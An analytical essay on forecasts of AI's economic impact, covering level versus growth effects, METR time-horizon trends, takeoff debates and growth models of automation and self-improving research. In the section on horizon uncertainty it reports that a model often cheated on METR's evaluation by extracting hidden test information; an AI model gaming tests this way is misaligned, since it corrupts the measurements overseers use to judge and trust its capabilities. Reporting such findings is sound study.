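Many estimates treat AI as a single shock of fixed size, including the 18 percent gain in Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek and Acemoglu's 0.71 percent. Both calculate the gain from using AI for the tasks it can help with at a given time. But AI keeps improving while firms are still adopting earlier versions. Suppose that today's AI would raise output by 10 percent over ten years of adoption, and that every two years AI improves enough to add another 10 percent over the ten years that follow. With a 2 percent baseline, growth would be 3 percent in the first two years, 4 percent in the next two, and 7 percent from the ninth year on, when five waves of adoption overlap. An estimate based only on today's AI would put growth at 3 percent for ten years and 2 percent after that.

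The opposite mistake is to assume that very capable AI must mean very fast growth. AI capability is a level, and output stops growing quickly once people have finished putting that capability to use. A superforecaster in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected annual growth of 10.4 percent in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, but also wrote that AI's contribution to the economy would be "largely realized by that time." If so, growth should have been falling back toward normal. The forecaster may have thought the question was about average growth from 2025 to 2050, which would remove the contradiction but imply an economy about 12 times as large by the end.

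People also mistake normal growth this year for proof that AI's total effect will be small. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give the example of AI that makes the workers behind innovation 20 percent more productive, which raises productivity growth from 2 to 2.4 percent. Normal economic fluctuations would hide the difference in any one year, but output would be about 4 percent larger after a decade and the gap would keep widening. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) makes a similar point: current data favor the skeptics, but forecasts of explosive growth are about later years. But a forecast of 30 percent growth by 2030 will be wrong if growth is still 3 percent in 2030, even if there are good reasons to expect it later.

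Another error is to judge a growth path by its endpoints. The $54.7 trillion economy that Karger and colleagues calculate for 2050 could come from steady growth of about 3.4 percent, or from 22 years of growth at 2.5 percent and three years at a little over 10 percent. The three fast years would make output about a quarter larger than if growth had stayed at 2.5 percent. Americans would have that extra output for about 16 years before 2050 if the fast years came in the early 2030s, but would have only just gained it if they came in the late 2040s.

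A five-year average can hide a boom that falls within those five years. One year of 30 percent growth and four years of 2 percent average out to 7.1 percent, which is about the top of the economists' 80 percent interval for the late 2040s. Asking about the fastest single year avoids this problem. Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, asked whether world output would grow at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. In October 2024 the site's combined forecast, from 165 people, was 57 percent. These were different people answering about the whole world, so the wording isn't the only reason their forecast differs from the economists'. But a forecaster could answer yes to Barnett's question and still forecast 3.5 percent growth for 2045 to 2049 without contradiction.

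Converting forecasts into a common unit can introduce errors too. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 points a year for a decade, and calculated that GDP would be almost 30 percent higher at the end. The 1.5 points compound to only 16 percent, and the rest comes from extra investment and gains that spread between industries. Cunningham lists the result as 2.5 points a year. The same forecast can therefore appear as 1.5 points, 2.5 points or 30 percent.

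AI Frontiers puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. It appears to apply the 30 percent growth in Epoch AI's GATE model to every year from 2026, although the model only reaches that rate by 2035. Even ten years of 30 percent growth would raise US output from about $31 trillion to only a little over $400 trillion, so the quadrillion is presumably the gap added up over the decade.

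### What would have to continue

A level effect becomes a growth effect only if new gains keep arriving. In the example of a 50 percent gain over five years, growth would stay at 10.6 percent only if AI supplied another 50 percent gain every five years. Five such gains in a row would make output 7.6 times as large as it would have been without AI. A smaller growth effect, such as the lasting one-point increase in Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, needs a new gain of 18 percent about every 17 years.

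*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three inventions to show how an invention can keep adding to growth. The light bulb made nearly all work easier and safer, but it stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo added to growth for longer because it led to other innovations. Factories had been driving their machines with belts connected to a central steam engine. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy, and firms could then redesign the whole factory because machines no longer had to stand near the engine. Each change gave a one-time gain, and the gains overlapped. The microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for longer still.

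Continued improvement in the core technology also matters, because it raises the level of output that firms are moving toward. Baily, Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. They warn that a more capable model does not raise productivity if it costs proportionately more to build and run. They conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their evidence runs to mid-2025 and concerns what kind of technology AI is, so it gives little idea of how large the gains will be.

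AI Frontiers argues that earlier technologies of this kind made people "permanently richer—but not permanently faster." But growth might have slowed without them. In that case, the century-long trend was itself a series of level effects, each arriving as the last one faded, and AI could be the next. Baily, Byrne and colleagues accept that generative AI may matter no more than earlier information technology, whose effects are already part of the historical trend. If so, adding the whole effect of generative AI to a 2 percent baseline would count some of the gain twice.

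The effect on research is harder to settle, and Korinek's papers differ on whether it would raise growth permanently. In 2023 he and his coauthors wrote that more productive cognitive workers would raise productivity growth "in perpetuity." In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. On that view, a one-time doubling of every scientist's productivity would bring another level effect. Growth would stay higher only if research effort kept growing faster than it did before AI.

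## What a 2030 date implies about 2029 and 2031

AI can keep raising growth after 2030 only if new gains keep arriving, and the most likely source of those gains is further progress in AI. If AI is going to surpass people at nearly everything by 2030, within about four years, it must already be improving quickly, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop improving once it matches people. This adjacent-years argument applies only to AI capability.

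### The argument, forward and backward

1. In late 2026, AI still falls short of people at much of their work, including most physical work and office work that needs judgment.
2. To surpass people at nearly all of it by the end of 2030, AI must close that gap in about four years, which takes rapid progress throughout.
3. The progress comes from more computing power, better algorithms and, increasingly, AI that does AI research. None of these depends on how AI compares with people, so none of them stops at human level.
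4. AI therefore keeps improving at a similar speed, and by 2031 and 2032 it is well above human level.

AI must surpass people at most tasks some time before it surpasses them at nearly everything, because the hardest tasks come last. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* offers a simple way to estimate how long before. If the share of an industry's tasks that take a person at least *T* hours is proportional to 1/*T*, then the share of tasks AI can't do halves each time the longest task it can do doubles in length. If that length doubles every six months, AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing about 97 percent of them (31 out of 32) in two years.

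If AI could do 97 percent of all tasks at the end of 2030, it would have been able to do 50 percent at the end of 2028 and 88 percent at the end of 2029. The share would rise by 38 percentage points in 2029, 9 in 2030 and only 2 in 2031, even though the longest task AI could do would keep quadrupling every year.

Windows on Theory describes the assumption behind this rule as very rough, and it ignores the delay between AI being able to do a task and firms using it. It also doesn't match the past 80 years, when the share of tasks that machines do grew slowly and steadily, never by anything like 38 points in a year.

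### How far AI has to go

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measure of the remaining gap. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes on half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length indicates how hard a task is, and that AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

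Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025), 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026), and 17.4 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, since only 5 of its 228 took people 16 hours or more. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

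The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026 is not the only one that has proved too cautious.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | January 2026 | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 12 hours in February, about a working week by November |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030 | Probably 4 to 10 hours by November |
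| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2028 | Probably 4 to 10 hours by November |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the January forecast after seven weeks because it already looked too conservative. The last two results in the table are estimates that assume the working-week figure is a 50 percent horizon, like METR's headline figures, and that the 80 percent horizon is still four to ten times shorter, as it was for models released earlier in the year.

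The length of a horizon is much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the tests. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The stable doubling time helps the adjacent-years argument, which depends more on the speed of progress than on the starting point.

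METR's standard tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. Most work does not, and AI does worse at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on checkable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

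### How fast it has to go

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of valuable work. If the horizon in some occupation is 1,000 times shorter than in software, that occupation is ten doublings behind. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI will reach software's present level there in three years, at the end of 2029. If it doubles every seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, that will take almost six years. The rapid scenario therefore requires the recent pace to last and to spread well beyond software.

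It is not clear that AI is improving as fast at real work as on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A fixed ratio of 33 would delay AI by only about five doublings, and one guess, from Windows on Theory, is that the penalty for messy real-world work is roughly fixed. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, so the ratio was rising. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but if the pattern holds, AI will probably not surpass people at nearly everything by 2030 unless progress on messy work speeds up sharply.

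Some doublings of task length also add more difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so recent progress is a better guide to the next few years than progress in 2023 or 2024.

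### What arrival by 2030 reveals about speed

Someone who is unsure how fast AI is improving should raise their estimate if they learn that AI will surpass people by 2030, because slow progress could not reach that level by then.

Suppose the gap is 8 units and AI improves by 1, 2 or 4 units a year, with probabilities of 50, 35 and 15 percent. The expected speed is 1.8 units a year (0.5 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 4). At 1 unit a year AI would need eight years, so arrival within four years rules out the slowest speed. The other two speeds had a combined probability of 50 percent, so their probabilities double to 70 and 30 percent.

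| Speed (units a year) | Probability at first | Years to close the gap | Probability given arrival within four years | Position after six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 4 | 70% | 4 units above people |
| 4 | 15% | 2 | 30% | 16 units above people |

The expected speed rises to 2.6 units a year (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4). After six years, at the end of 2032, AI is on average 7.6 units above people, almost as far above them as it is below them today.

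The rapid scenario covers any arrival by the end of 2030, so it includes the fastest cases, which account for most of the distance above human level in 2032. If it covered only arrivals during 2030, a speed of 4 would be impossible too, because AI would have arrived in 2028. The speed would have to be 2, barely more than the original 1.8.

The less likely a forecaster thinks the rapid scenario is, the more assuming it happens should change their expectations. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave it a 14 percent chance. If they were unsure only about speed, the scenario would cover the fastest seventh of the futures they consider possible.

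### A smaller gap instead of a faster pace

AI could also arrive early because it had less far to go than people thought. If the gap were only 4 units, AI would close it within four years at any of the three speeds. Arrival by 2030 would not rule out any of these speeds, so the expected speed would stay at 1.8.

A forecaster who is unsure about both the size of the gap and the speed of progress should attribute AI's arrival by 2030 partly to a smaller gap and partly to faster progress. Suppose that gaps of 4 and 8 units are equally likely. AI arrives by 2030 in every case with the small gap and in half the cases with the large one, so its arrival raises the probability of the small gap from 1/2 to 2/3. The expected speed rises only from 1.8 to about 2.1.

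Forecasters have revised both numbers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Another was that he narrowed the gap, lowering the 80 percent horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years of human work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the faster pace. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were no longer sure that any finite horizon marks the arrival of such an AI, which suggests that nobody knows the size of the gap very well.

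A small gap would weaken the argument without refuting it. It would remove the reason to expect faster progress than usual, but in 2031 AI would still be improving at its usual pace, which is now about tenfold a year on software tasks.

### Whether progress would stop at human level

Progress could level off near human ability. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and Windows on Theory notes that progress could slow if AI has to run experiments to learn more. A plateau seems most likely where people have to grade the work, since AI might stop improving once its graders could no longer recognize better work. Where a computer can check the answer, a model can learn by trial and error without human examples.

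The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly steadily for decades, except for a plateau near human level between about 1997 and 2007. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer built specially for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and IBM then retired it. Chess programs later became far stronger than any person, so the plateau was only a delay. But a ten-year delay starting in 2030 would make the argument's conclusion for 2031 and 2032 wrong.

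A general plateau is harder to believe because AI's abilities are so uneven. It will reach human level at nearly everything only when its weakest skills catch up, and by then it will have been above human level at many others for years. AI as a whole would stay near human level only if progress stopped in hundreds of skills at about the same time.

Technologies often follow an S-curve, in which progress speeds up, slows and then stops. METR does not fit one to its data because growth in time horizons has not slowed. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Progress after AI reaches human level would depend heavily on the height of any ceiling. On a standard (logistic) S-curve whose ceiling is 25 percent above human level, AI would still be improving at 64 percent of its top speed when it reached human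 level. It would improve noticeably in 2031 but never get far above people.

Limits on spending are a more serious problem, because they could take effect around 2030. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026...* (2026). If spending kept rising 80 percent a year, it would reach $7.8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current US GDP. Some of this money goes on things other than AI, but spending can't grow that fast much beyond 2030. There are already signs of strain. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reported that Alphabet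 and Meta now spend more cash than they take in.

Windows on Theory cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train models doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. Suppose chips give 40 percent more computing power per dollar each year, as under Moore's law, and spending grows only 10 percent a year. Computing power would then rise by about 54 percent a year, which is less than a third of the current pace measured in doublings. If computing power accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress would slow by about a third.

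That would still leave AI improving quickly in 2031, unless better algorithms also became harder to find. AI that does AI research could instead speed progress up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop the current acceleration. Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

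### Why a sudden leap is unlikely

The adjacent-years argument is also evidence against a sudden leap in AI capability from today's level. If AI closes the gap by 2030 through fast, continuous progress, it will be clearly better in 2027, better again in 2028 and ahead of people at most tasks in 2029. If AI instead made little progress until 2029 and reached human level in 2030, it would have to cover all 8 units in one year, twice the fastest speed in the example.

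Recent experience fits continuous progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs would cause a leap in 2025. METR's horizon doubled every 135 days that year, faster than every 185 days in 2024, but there were no very large jumps.

Other technologies have made sudden leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a study of 37 technological trends by the research project AI Impacts, which measured each leap by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten leaps would clearly have taken more than a century each, and five more would have taken between ten and a hundred years. For example, AI Impacts (2015) tracked how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The first nonstop flight, in a First World War bomber in 1919, made 351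 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the first intercontinental missile, in 1957, made about 500.

The project set out to collect cases of sudden progress, so its count probably overstates how common they are. Still, even a small chance of a leap to human-level AI matters.

The study's measure also works oddly for AI because AI is improving so fast. If AI would reach human level in 2030 at its current pace, a leap to that level tomorrow would skip only four years of progress, too few for the study's ten-year category. At the current rate, a ten-year leap in METR's time horizon would be a ten-billionfold increase. A large discontinuity in AI is therefore unlikely by this standard, but the change could still feel sudden to someone living through those four years.

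### The takeoff debate

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and researchers have long disagreed about how long it will take. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is far faster than the surveyed economists expect.

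Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, someone will build slightly worse AI, which would already transform the economy. Companies also have every reason to look for improvements, so they are unlikely to leave a huge one for a single project to find. This is close to the part of the adjacent-years argument that reasons backward from 2030 to 2029.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Christiano in a series of written debates in 2021. He argued that some abilities appear suddenly once a system crosses a threshold. His example was that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans went to the Moon. He also doubted that weaker AI would noticeably raise GDP, because regulation and other obstacles would keep it out of much of the economy. Output could then look normal until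 AI was so powerful that the obstacles no longer mattered.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions on which they disagreed. Christiano gave AI an 8 percent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had considered the result only about twice as likely as Christiano had.

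The adjacent-years argument supports Christiano on capability but leaves Yudkowsky's point about GDP unanswered. AI could improve steadily from 2027 to 2032 while output grew at its normal rate, if firms were slow to adopt it or if the tasks still done by humans limited growth.

Growth data would start to show the result of Christiano's test quite soon. Suppose that world output first doubled within a single year in 2032. For takeoff to count as slow, output would also have to double over a four-year period that ended before 2032, and so began by the start of 2028. World output has recently grown about 3 percent a year. If it is still growing at about that rate in 2030 and AI has surpassed people at nearly everything, takeoff will be fast by Christiano's definition unless the one-year doubling comes after 2032 or never happens.

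## How automation could speed growth up

Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to grow about 19 percent a year for four years. Capable AI produces nothing until someone builds machines to run it and gives it work, so anyone forecasting such fast growth has to explain where the extra output would come from. In growth models, it could come from a country building AI workers the way it builds machines, from firms automating a large share of all tasks within a few years, or from AI taking over the research that makes everything else more productive.

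### Workers that can be built

Economists usually describe output as produced by labor and capital (machines, buildings and software). A common version is *Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7, where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labor and *A* total factor productivity. Doubling both capital and labor doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises it only 23 percent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23), because a clerk with two computers does not do twice the work. As capital accumulates, each added dollar of it raises output by less, until a country saves only enough to replace what wears out. After that, growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

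If machines can do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output, and the yield on capital stops falling. Output is then *Y* = *aK*, where *a* is the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. People save a share *s* of output and invest it, and a share *δ* of the capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by *saK* − *δK* in a year. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

growth = *s* × *a* − *δ*

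A country that saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year grows 2.5 percent a year if each unit of capital produces 0.3 units of output a year (0.25 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.025). If each unit produces 1, growth is 20 percent, and at 1.4 it reaches 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth. The rise in the growth rate would last and would need no new inventions.

How much a unit of capital yields depends mostly on the price of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu used the US labor force and capital stock to calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for growth to pass 30 percent a year. Assuming that an AI worker does the work of an average American, technology stands still, and the saving rate is 20 percent, they found that it would have to cost less than about $15,000 to build. They estimate that the actual cost is about the same, multiplying a best guess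 of the human brain's speed, about 10^15 operations a second, by the price of computing in 2023. They also consider an estimate of the brain's speed that is ten times higher, which would make the cost $150,000.

The table shows what their model implies for a country with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

| Cost of an AI worker | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
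| $15,000 | 1.5 | 32.5% |
| $27,000 | 1.0 | 20% |
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 2.5% |

A tenfold change in one uncertain number is therefore enough to turn explosive growth into ordinary growth. The $15,000 is rough for other reasons too. At the paper's chip prices, it pays for one year of computing, and buying the hardware would cost two to three times as much. On the other hand, a computer can run 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee works. Chips also wear out faster than 5 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if depreciation were 30 percent, a country would have to save 40 percent of its output to reach explosive growth, a savings rate some East Asian countries have achieved. But they also cite a trend in which the price of computing halves every two and a half years. If the trend holds, the hardware will cost about a seventh as much in 2030 as in 2023.

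Robots could matter more than chips, but the calculation leaves them out. The paper gives a cost of around $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot system. If every AI worker needed one, the yield would be about 0.4 and growth about 5 percent. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, the cost would be $25,000 per person replaced, and growth would be about 21 percent. So even with AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, the price and durability of robots could determine whether growth is merely good or faster than any country has sustained.

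In the 2025 essay *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that economists overlook this mechanism because they learn to sort inputs into labor and capital. The AI he has in mind would have features of both. It could found companies, do research and learn new jobs, as labor does, but factories could also produce more of it, as they do with capital. An economist who thinks of such AI as ordinary capital will expect diminishing returns as human workers become scarce.

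The survey by Karger and colleagues fits Byrnes's diagnosis to some extent. Economists who expect most adults to stay in the labor force even in the rapid scenario seem to imagine AI as a tool that people use. But they may also doubt that the robots will arrive, or that firms will adopt them. Economists who write growth models do not make the mistake Byrnes describes. In 2001, Robin Hanson modeled machines that replace workers. In his model, output grows 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence spreads and about 40 percent a year afterward, roughly the rate at which computing improves. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the research on growth and advanced AI, conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate across a wide range of models. They think automating research would speed up this change but might not produce it alone.

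A more serious objection is that more workers might only produce more of the same goods. If the human population doubled, output could double too, but mostly because there would be twice as many people to feed and house. AI workers wouldn't need food or housing, so the extra output would have to go to the same number of people, who might not want ten times as many cars. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this objection, but reply that most countries could raise output many times over, without new technology, by producing for everyone what their richest residents already have.

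The supply of land is also fixed. If land and other fixed resources account for 10 percent of output, a tenfold rise in machines lowers the yield on each machine by about a fifth (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79), and growth falls from 20 to 15 percent. This slowdown is mild, but it assumes that machines can partly substitute for scarce land. If they can't, growth would slow much more.

### A burst while firms automate

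Output can also jump to a higher level while firms hand tasks over to machines, even if growth later returns to normal. Suppose ten people make one product at a time. Each does a different one-hour step in turn, so the product takes ten hours. Machines then learn to do nine of the steps almost instantly, and all ten people work on the last one. If they can divide it perfectly, they finish in six minutes, and output is 100 times as high.

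Erdil and Besiroglu get the same figure from a model of the whole economy in which AI automates 90 percent of tasks. They assume that doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another, and the degree of substitution they use is within the range that studies of US capital and labor support. A hundredfold gain would keep growth above 30 percent a year if it arrived within about 17 years.

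They trust this argument less than their others, for good reason. The hundredfold figure assumes practically unlimited machine labor on automated tasks. If AI added only nine times the labor that people supply now, output could rise tenfold at most, even with every task automated. In 2023, they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the US labor force of 165 million. At $15,000 per simulated worker, matching that labor force would cost about $2.5 trillion, a little over three times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest this year. At $150,000 it would cost $25 trillion, and the burst could not happen until chips became cheaper.

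Automation can be gradual. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose 2018 work Erdil and Besiroglu summarize, treat AI as the latest step in a process that has gone on for two centuries. In their model, growth can stay modest even when automation is nearly complete, because people still do some essential tasks that machines can't speed up. By the same arithmetic that produced the hundredfold gain, if firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows about 2 percent a year (1/0.99² ≈ 1.02), much as it has for the past century. For 30 percent growth, they would have to automate about an eighth of the remaining tasks each year. Under this model, past growth shows only that automation has been slow so far, so it isn't evidence against a burst.

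Regulation could keep growth slow. Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the data that AI companies may use, or require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that such rules would block explosive growth, because the gains from letting AI work would be enormous and blocking it would require countries to cooperate for decades. They expect regulation to work like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They cite Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s onward, and Parliament had abandoned the bans by the 1840s.

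This example supports them less than they suggest, because growth rates depend on how long a delay lasts and Britain kept its bans for some sixty years. A tenfold gain spread over sixty years adds only about 4 percentage points a year to growth. Rules on particular uses of AI, such as a requirement that a licensed doctor sign every prescription, are also easier to enforce than an export ban.

### Research that feeds itself

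AI workers and a burst of automation can both raise output with today's technology. Research can improve the technology itself. The standard account is the semi-endogenous growth model, in which technology improves because people do research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*λ* / *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up with more research, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

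Technology grows at a constant rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. In that case, *λ* times the growth rate of research effort equals *φ* times the growth rate of technology, so technology grows at *λ*/*φ* times the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated in 2020 that *λ*/*φ* is about 0.32 for the US economy. With that ratio, if research effort grows 4 percent a year, total factor productivity grows about 1.3 percent a year, which is near the recent rate.

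A one-time rise in research effort therefore produces a level effect. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then grows 4 percent a year as before, and *λ* is 1, productivity growth jumps from 1.3 to 2.6 percent. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 1.7 percent after 17 years. In the long run it returns to 1.3 percent, and productivity is permanently 25 percent higher than it would have been (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25). This reasoning underlies the later of Korinek's two views, in which more research effort raises the stock of ideas but not its long-run growth. AI would have the same effect if it doubled every scientist's productivity once.

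AI that does research could speed growth up more, because research effort would grow with the technology. Suppose AI does all research on a fixed number of computers, and doubling the technology level *A* doubles the research they can do. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the speed of progress by 2^*λ*, because more research gets done, and divides it by 2^*φ*, because ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *φ*, stays constant if they are equal, and slows down if *φ* is greater. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the number *r\** to make essentially the same comparison for AI software.

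With Bloom's estimate for the whole economy, automated research alone would fail this test badly. If *λ* is 1, *φ* is about 3.1, and each doubling of technology would cut the growth rate by more than three quarters. But the computers need not stay fixed. If output pays for more of them, research effort grows for a second reason. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as *A* × *K*^*β*, where *β* is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output and lower if land or energy holds it back. Suppose that machines and research effort both double. In the long run, better technology multiplies output by 2^(*λ*/*φ*) and the extra machines multiply it by 2^*β*. Output more than doubles if

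*λ*/*φ* + *β* > 1

When that happens, the next round of investment is more than twice as large, and growth keeps accelerating. With Bloom's 0.32, *β* only has to exceed 0.68. If *β* is 1, the growth rate rises by about a quarter each time output doubles. An economy growing 20 percent a year would reach 25 percent after one doubling and 31 percent after two, which would take about six years in total. Because ideas are getting harder to find, research alone cannot make growth accelerate, but an economy that can also build its own workers is hardly affected. This is also why Trammell and Korinek give automated production the larger role.

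History gives the model some support. Before about 1900, a richer world fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated over many centuries. Then birth rates fell as incomes rose, which broke the link between output and the number of researchers, and growth stopped accelerating, as the model predicts. Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restore the link, and tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Economists still argue about how well the model fits the distant past, where the data are poor. Some growth economists think institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of researchers.

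### Feedback between industries

Growth can accelerate even if no single industry could sustain the acceleration alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better technology in one industry speeds up research in others. For example, suppose that AI research capacity is the product of software efficiency and computing power, and that a 1 percent rise in capacity eventually makes software 0.8 percent better and chips 0.3 percent better. Neither improvement is enough to sustain acceleration, but together they raise capacity by 1.1 percent, slightly more than the original rise.

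Davidson and colleagues call this a technological feedback loop, and add an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if the two loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. They calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. When AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other industries, the simulated economy reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so growth would keep accelerating only until something outside the model stopped it. Tasks that AI can't do slow growth in the simulation, but it still reaches a singularity if automation advances quickly enough.

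The result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in each industry, which economists know only roughly. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop would be strong enough by itself at about 50 percent for better AI software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for building more chips. The last loop is the most likely to be strong enough, but it depends on chip factories, which take years to build. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and they draw on mathematical work by two of Davidson's coauthors, so they are not independent support for the simulation. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers still have to measure the condition for acceleration with economic feedback included.

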